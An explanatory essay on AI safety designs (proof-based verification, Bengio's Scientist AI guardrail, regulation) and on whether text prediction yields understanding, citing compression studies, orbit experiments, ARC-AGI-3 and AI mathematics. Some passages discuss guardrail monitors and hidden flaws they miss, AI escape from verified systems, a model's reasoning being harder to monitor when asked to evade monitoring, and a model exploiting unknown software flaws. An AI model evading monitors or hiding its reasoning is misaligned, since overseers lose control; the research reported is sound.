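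Proofs suit language models particularly well because errors are easy to catch. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small verified program checks every proof and makes the model try again if the proof is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. People can then rely on the result without understanding the proof or the model that wrote it.

This counts against the second step of the argument. As models get better at writing proofs, verification takes less work, so k could fall with scale. Sutton's lesson would then favour safety, because a general method trained with a lot of compute would replace experts' manual work. Dalrymple's team also expects verification to take much less work for later systems, because people can reuse good specifications and verification tools, whereas thorough testing has to start again with each new AI.

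The remaining difficulty is stating exactly what to prove. Programmers can specify that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but nobody can yet express "this model will never deceive its users" as a statement about the model's parameters. For now, AI-written proofs can do more to secure the software around an AI than to establish the AI's goals. Securing that software is still useful because an AI trying to break out of a verified system would have fewer flaws to exploit.

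### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to keep large trained networks but train them to do something different. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build it. LawZero describes its model as an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature but has no preference about how things turn out.

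The most detailed design is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its first step is to rewrite the training text. If a web page says that a drug is harmless, the rewritten text says that a certain author made that claim on a certain date. The network must then estimate how likely it is that the drug is harmless, which is one possible explanation for why the author made the claim. An ordinary language model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the text it learns to predict. Bengio and his co-authors want their network to treat expressions of such drives as evidence about the people who wrote them.

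Their second rule is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Developers may train the network to predict what would happen if they used it, but they may not choose one version over another because using it led to results they liked.

Separate software then decides what to do with the predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent proposing to install a patch. Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm with and without the patch, and the separate software would block the installation if the patch raised the risk too much. *AI Safety* recommends using this check alongside independent verification and controls on the whole system.

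Bengio's team also proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among randomly generated predictors, R is the largest share of dangerous ones found at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to give many coordinated wrong answers to hide a serious danger, which would rarely happen by chance. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions.

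Networks that know French are vanishingly rare among randomly generated ones, yet training finds one easily because knowing French lowers the loss. That explanation doesn't carry over to dangerous predictors, because R compares predictors with equal loss. Training might still favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate ones for some reason nobody has noticed. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a limit on C, and nobody has measured C or R for a real system.

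The first two steps of the argument largely don't apply to this design. People choose the form of the data and the rules of training, but the network learns about the world for itself and can grow with compute. Part of the safety tax comes from rewriting a web-sized collection of text, which would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't give a finished method. The ban on rewarding outcomes could add even more to the tax, since reinforcement learning on the results of actions has driven much of the recent progress in AI agents. Bengio and colleagues treat competitive performance as a separate assumption, so k is unknown.

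Scientist AI would not be fully transparent either, although LawZero promises "fully interpretable and auditable predictions" on its website. The design can show the statements behind a prediction, each with its estimated probability, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. But Bengio's team acknowledges that the network could encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

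LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced results. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. These sums are large for a non-profit but small compared with a frontier lab's budget.

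LawZero may not need to match the labs' spending. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and it might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. A guardrail doesn't have to beat the leading models, because companies would buy it to use with them.

The guardrail must still understand what those models are doing. If it were 1.9 years behind the agent it was watching, it might not recognise a dangerous action. Checking work is often easier than doing it, as with proofs, but a flaw that a much better programmer has hidden on purpose may be extremely hard to find. Even with a good guardrail, the system doing the work would still be opaque.

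### Changing what wins

The third step assumes that the most capable system wins, but rules can change which system wins. Airlines compete fiercely, yet none can gain an advantage by flying passengers in uncertified aircraft, because the law requires all of them to use certified ones. Dalrymple's team argues that developers of sufficiently risky AI should likewise have to show that it is safe before using it.

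Safety can also pay for itself. According to figures the team cites, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4 percent a decade. Bridge buyers have good reason to pay for that engineering because they want their bridges to stay up. AI customers will similarly pay for systems that make fewer mistakes. They have less reason to pay for protection against a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, so a law would matter most for that kind of risk.

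A national law would not bind developers in other countries, so governments would need an agreement too. Dalrymple's team hopes proofs would help, because each side could check the other's system against a shared specification without trusting the people who built it. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which were possible partly because countries could verify each other's activities. But a proof covers only the system a country chooses to show, so inspectors would still have to look for secret ones.

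The delay formula roughly measures the incentive to cheat. If everyone used a safe design with a hundredfold penalty, a developer that secretly returned to ordinary training with the same compute would gain a lead of nearly two years. Waiting two years before enforcing the rule would not remove this lead, because ordinary training would have improved as well. The agreement would have to last until the penalty had shrunk, or until safe systems were good enough to defend against opaque ones.

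Governments have so far done more to support safe designs than to require them. In February 2026, seven months before the funding announcement, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. Public money can cover some of the safety tax for one developer, but that developer's competitors can still avoid it.

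## Whether predicting text well amounts to understanding

Safe designs have to compete with ordinarily trained systems only if ordinary training keeps making those systems more capable. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, and people have disagreed since GPT-2 about how capable this can make it. Some argue that predicting text extremely well requires understanding what it is about, so a low enough prediction loss must bring general intelligence. Sceptics reply that a network can predict well by imitating what people have already written, and will fail at tasks where imitation is not enough. If the sceptics are right, AI progress could stall before AI becomes dangerous.

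### Why prediction is compression

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor. A compression program shortens a file by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal length for a symbol with probability p is

code length = −log₂ p bits

A symbol with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode, one with a probability of 0.25 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10.

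*Arithmetic coding* comes very close to this ideal for a whole message. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's part, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the model gives the two tokens of a short message probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the final interval is 0.125 wide, and identifying it takes about −log₂ 0.125 = 3 bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

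With natural logarithms, the loss on those two words is 1.04 per word. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to 1.5 bits per word, again 3 bits for the pair. Training that lowers the loss therefore shortens the compressed text by the same proportion. The equivalence also works in reverse, because a program that compresses a text to L bits has in effect given that text a probability of 2^−L.

Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind put this into practice in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using Chinchilla as the predictor. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4 percent. PNG, an image format, compressed the photographs to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the recordings to 30.3 percent. This is good evidence that a text predictor can pick up unfamiliar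 patterns from its input. The figures leave out the size of the model, so this isn't a practical way to save disk space. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test collection was one gigabyte.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved, which is consistent with the rough link between loss and overall ability.

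In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied compression inside the network by estimating how much a model's internal activity reveals about the text it has just read and about the text that comes next. Ideally, a network would keep only the information about its input that helps it predict. An open model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about the coming text. Then, as its loss levelled off, it spent most of its training discarding information about the input. A version with 1 billion parameters never did this.

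Across 47 open-weight models, closeness to the ideal correlated with average benchmark scores at 0.52. This fits the idea that learning means keeping what matters, but the correlation is only moderate. The figure is also based on single tokens. Even the widest measure that Conklin and colleagues used covers only four tokens, so it can't show whether a model has followed a long argument.

### The last fractions of a bit

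Compression alone doesn't explain why a predictor should become intelligent. Gwern tries to explain this with the *pretraining argument*, which describes what a network must learn at each stage to keep reducing its error. The table gives the approximate figures from *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

| What the model has learned | Error in bits per character |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, so every character is equally likely | 8 |
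| How often letters and spaces occur | 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to begin to make sense | 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a person | 0.7 |

A model learning to predict text picks up the easy patterns first because they are common and greatly improve its predictions. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to remove. A model might write that a man is alive and, ten sentences later, that he is dead. Avoiding such mistakes improves the average prediction by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, but it requires keeping track of what has happened in the story. Other errors come from not knowing that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, or from not following the schemes of a dozen rivals at a dinner party. Gwern concludes that "nothing less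 than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

Gwern also compares language models to people. Nearly everyone picks up cups and walks down stairs equally well, but people differ in a few rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A tiny improvement in a model's average prediction may therefore matter a great deal if it comes in rare but important cases.

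The argument is weakened by the fact that real models are not ideal predictors, and an average can hide where their errors are. Suppose only 1 percent of characters depend on reasoning, and a person's error is 0.7 bits on every kind of character. A model that has memorised far more names, dates and quotations might reduce its error on the other 99 percent to 0.68 bits. It could then have an error of 2.68 bits on the characters that need reasoning and still match the person's average of 0.7. On those characters, the person would typically give the right answer a probability of 62 percent and the model only 16 percent. Matching the human average would therefore be impressive but would not prove that a model reasons like a person.

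### The sceptics' case

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist accepted most of the pretraining argument but doubted that the next affordable increases in scale would make models noticeably smarter. nostalgebraist thought scaling mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work but remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". By the time the essay appeared, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

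The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues made a more basic objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a language model learns only the form of language and has no access to what people mean by it. It joins sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". People then read meaning into the result because they are used to text that somebody wrote to tell them something, so on this view fluent text is not evidence of understanding.

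The science fiction writer Ted Chiang started from compression, as Gwern did. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), he recalled a photocopier that labeled three rooms on a house's floor plan with the same area, although the original gave three different areas. To save space, the machine had stored one label and reused it for the others that looked similar. The copy was sharp, so the mistake was hard to notice. Chiang thought chatbots lose details of the web in a similar way and fill the gaps with plausible inventions.

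Chiang agreed that the best way to compress a large collection of sums is to know the rules of arithmetic. He took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it had not learned those rules. His disagreement with Gwern was therefore partly about what networks had learned so far, and better networks could settle that part.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to how people measure intelligence. He distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by training it on enough data, but a program that beats everyone at chess may be unable to learn draughts. A model trained on much of the web could therefore score highly because of extensive practice, even if it had very little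 intelligence. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test how well a system handles tasks it has not practised.

### Do networks only interpolate?

Sceptics often say that networks merely *interpolate*, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. The meaning is clear with one variable. Someone who knows a child's height at 6 and at 10 interpolates to estimate it at 8, and *extrapolates* to estimate it at 15.

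An image or a passage of text involves thousands of variables, and the usual definition then says that a new case counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) how rarely this happens. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. A new point will probably be a weighted average of the existing ones only if there are more than about

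2^(d/2) / d

of them. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. A colour picture only 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 dimensions, so no collection of pictures could come close. By this definition, image networks extrapolate nearly every time they classify a new picture, and they often do so correctly.

This refutes the literal claim, but sceptics usually mean the looser claim that a new problem resembles familiar ones in some abstract way, perhaps because the same method works with different numbers. There is no agreed measure of that resemblance. After a model solves a problem, a determined sceptic can always find similar earlier work, so the claim needs tests designed before the result is known.

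### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also finds the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

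They then gave the network some extra training on the force acting on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple program the true positions, speeds and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the method could have found the law if the network had been using it.

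Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often made mistakes that left the same moves legal. They had apparently learned as much about the board as their task needed. The pretraining still helped on a new task, judging which player had more pieces. A transformer with it was right 95.6 percent of the time, and one without it 75.4 percent.

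Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten true values of the force, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, but the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the failure was in recognising where the law applied.

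Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the network's failure to its design in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The original experiment had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training neighbouring positions looked as unrelated as random words. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network more robust.

When Liu and colleagues gave their network 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, as if it were using Kepler's method. When they gave it only the last two, its activity encoded the force almost exactly, which is closer to Newton's method. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less well. Better prediction therefore doesn't always bring a deeper explanation, and Liu and colleagues call prediction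 "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

This is a real problem for the pretraining argument, but the training data were unusually narrow. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed a perfect ellipse, and once a network had fitted the ellipse, learning about forces couldn't improve its predictions. Web text also describes tides, spacecraft and physics exercises, and one law that covers them all may take less space to store than separate rules. Gwern's argument depends on this variety. The experiments show that without it a network can predict well and still miss the true law, which is a reason to doubt any claim that a network must have found the law because its predictions are good.

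### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's series of tests, introduced the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in March. Each task is a small game with no instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, which avoid language and outside knowledge so that having read the web should help as little as possible.

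The leading models did terribly at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The test software partly caused the low score, which tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

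According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark in September with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent by December, also with software that preserves hidden reasoning.

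The more important result is how quickly Astra learned. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions each successful player took. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

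This nearly meets Chollet's standard. Counting actions measures only the experience a player gets inside a game, but Chollet's definition also counts earlier experience, and Astra had an enormous amount of training before its first move. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, a system that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need is doing more than recalling what it has read.

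While playing, Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording objects, rules and planned moves. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He has a point about the value of such models, but ARC Prize says Astra generated the notation itself. If nobody built it in, the result also supports Gwern's view that training can produce such structure. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so neither side can be sure.

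### Solving open problems

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can go beyond its training text, because the text can't contain a proof that nobody has found. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the help of internal Claude models.

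Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support one sceptical explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A conjecture about all whole numbers is false if it fails for one, and a fast program may find that number without any deep idea.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found almost the same share in a different collection, the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, of which only 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on more than nine in ten, but each result took the equivalent of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

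The proofs might still recombine known methods, but this would limit them much less than it sounds. Every proof does so in one sense, since it consists of steps that mathematicians accept. If a field has 1,000 known techniques and a proof uses five of them in order, there are 1,000⁵ (one quadrillion) possible sequences, and finding one that works is a large part of what people call originality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use elsewhere once they understood them.

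AI looks much less original in other research. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* graded six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

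This may be partly because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research question is worth asking. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best where answers are verifiable. If that is right, language models can have new ideas, but may still have few good ones where no program can score them.

### Which predictions failed

nostalgebraist's prediction about abstract reasoning failed. A model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is neither banal nor weak at abstract reasoning. However, another part of the essay has aged well. nostalgebraist argued that simply prompting a pretrained model greatly underestimates it, because training rewards it for continuing a text as the writer would, mistakes included. To find out what a mouse can do, researchers put food at the end of a maze, and the essay recommended giving language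 models an equally direct signal.

Developers have since done this on a huge scale with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be drawing out abilities that prediction had already produced, as Pachocki thinks, or it may be adding new ones. We can't tell which from the results in mathematics, because the models that achieved them were trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't prove the pure form of the pretraining argument, that prediction alone would be enough.

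Chiang's comparison still fits the way a model can invent a plausible detail when it has lost the real one. It doesn't fit the new proofs, since even a perfect copy of the web would not have contained them. Bender's claim about meaning still stands because it never depended on test scores. A person can consistently hold that a model proves theorems without meaning anything by them, but that lack of meaning would be no reason to expect the model to be harmless.

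Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency is still useful, and it led to one of the best tests available. However, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he found progress to be twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects AGI sooner.

These failures strengthen the case that dangerous AI could come soon. The sceptical readings gave reasons to expect a barrier that more training could not cross, most naturally at unfamiliar puzzles or original mathematics, and AI has now got past both. Dangerous AI could also come soon even if training on prediction alone isn't enough, as long as developers can afford whatever combination of training works. Epoch AI's evidence of weak judgement on open-ended work still counts against an early arrival. That weakness could delay abilities such as running a long campaign against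 human opponents, where success is hard to score and a program can't practise millions of times.

### Could recombination alone be dangerous?

Even if the sceptics are right that AI only rearranges what people already know, some dangers would remain, because many harmful acts need no new ideas. A person who breaks into a computer typically chains together known techniques, and the attack works or fails regardless of what the attacker understands. A program can also easily check whether an attack succeeded, which makes hacking more like mathematics than open-ended research.

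OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built from software flaws of the previous three months, because models might have seen older ones in training. With its usual safeguards off, Astra succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. The people whose software has these flaws are at risk whether or not the discovery counts as recombination, as it might if the flaws were of familiar kinds.

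A model can predict the text in Gwern's dinner party example well only if it can work out what schemers will do next. This makes imitation a risk in itself, because a model that has learned to predict deception has much of the skill needed to deceive, even if it has no goal of deceiving anyone.

If AI could only recombine existing ideas, that would still rule out some of the more extreme scenarios. In Yudkowsky's early account, an AI invents nanotechnology, which would take a good deal of new science and engineering. An AI that could not produce these would have to rely on means that people already know about and can partly defend against.

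### Would a patchwork be easier to understand?

The orbit network behaved as if it followed separate rules of thumb instead of one law. Such a network might seem easier to understand, since each rule could be simple. It might also be safer, because a system without a consistent picture of the world would have trouble carrying out a long plan.

But testing is less informative when a system is a patchwork of rules. If a system follows one law everywhere, a test in one situation is good evidence of how it behaves in others. If it instead has 1,000 separate rules, each covering a thousandth of the situations it meets, 1,000 random tests would still be expected to miss about 37 percent of them. Someone who reads one rule also learns nothing about the next. The five formulas that Vafa and colleagues extracted fit on a page, but none of them helps a reader understand gravity or predict a sixth formula.

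A network that has found a real law should be easier to explain than one that has not, provided people already know the law. Liu and colleagues could look for the force inside their network because they knew from Newton what to look for, and they name this as a limitation of their method. If an AI discovered a principle that no person knew, researchers could miss it even if the AI's internal model were short and elegant.

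People can read much of the shorthand in Astra's notes on the ARC games, which gives some hope. But Astra scored best when the software also preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. OpenAI also says that in tests where the models were asked to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.
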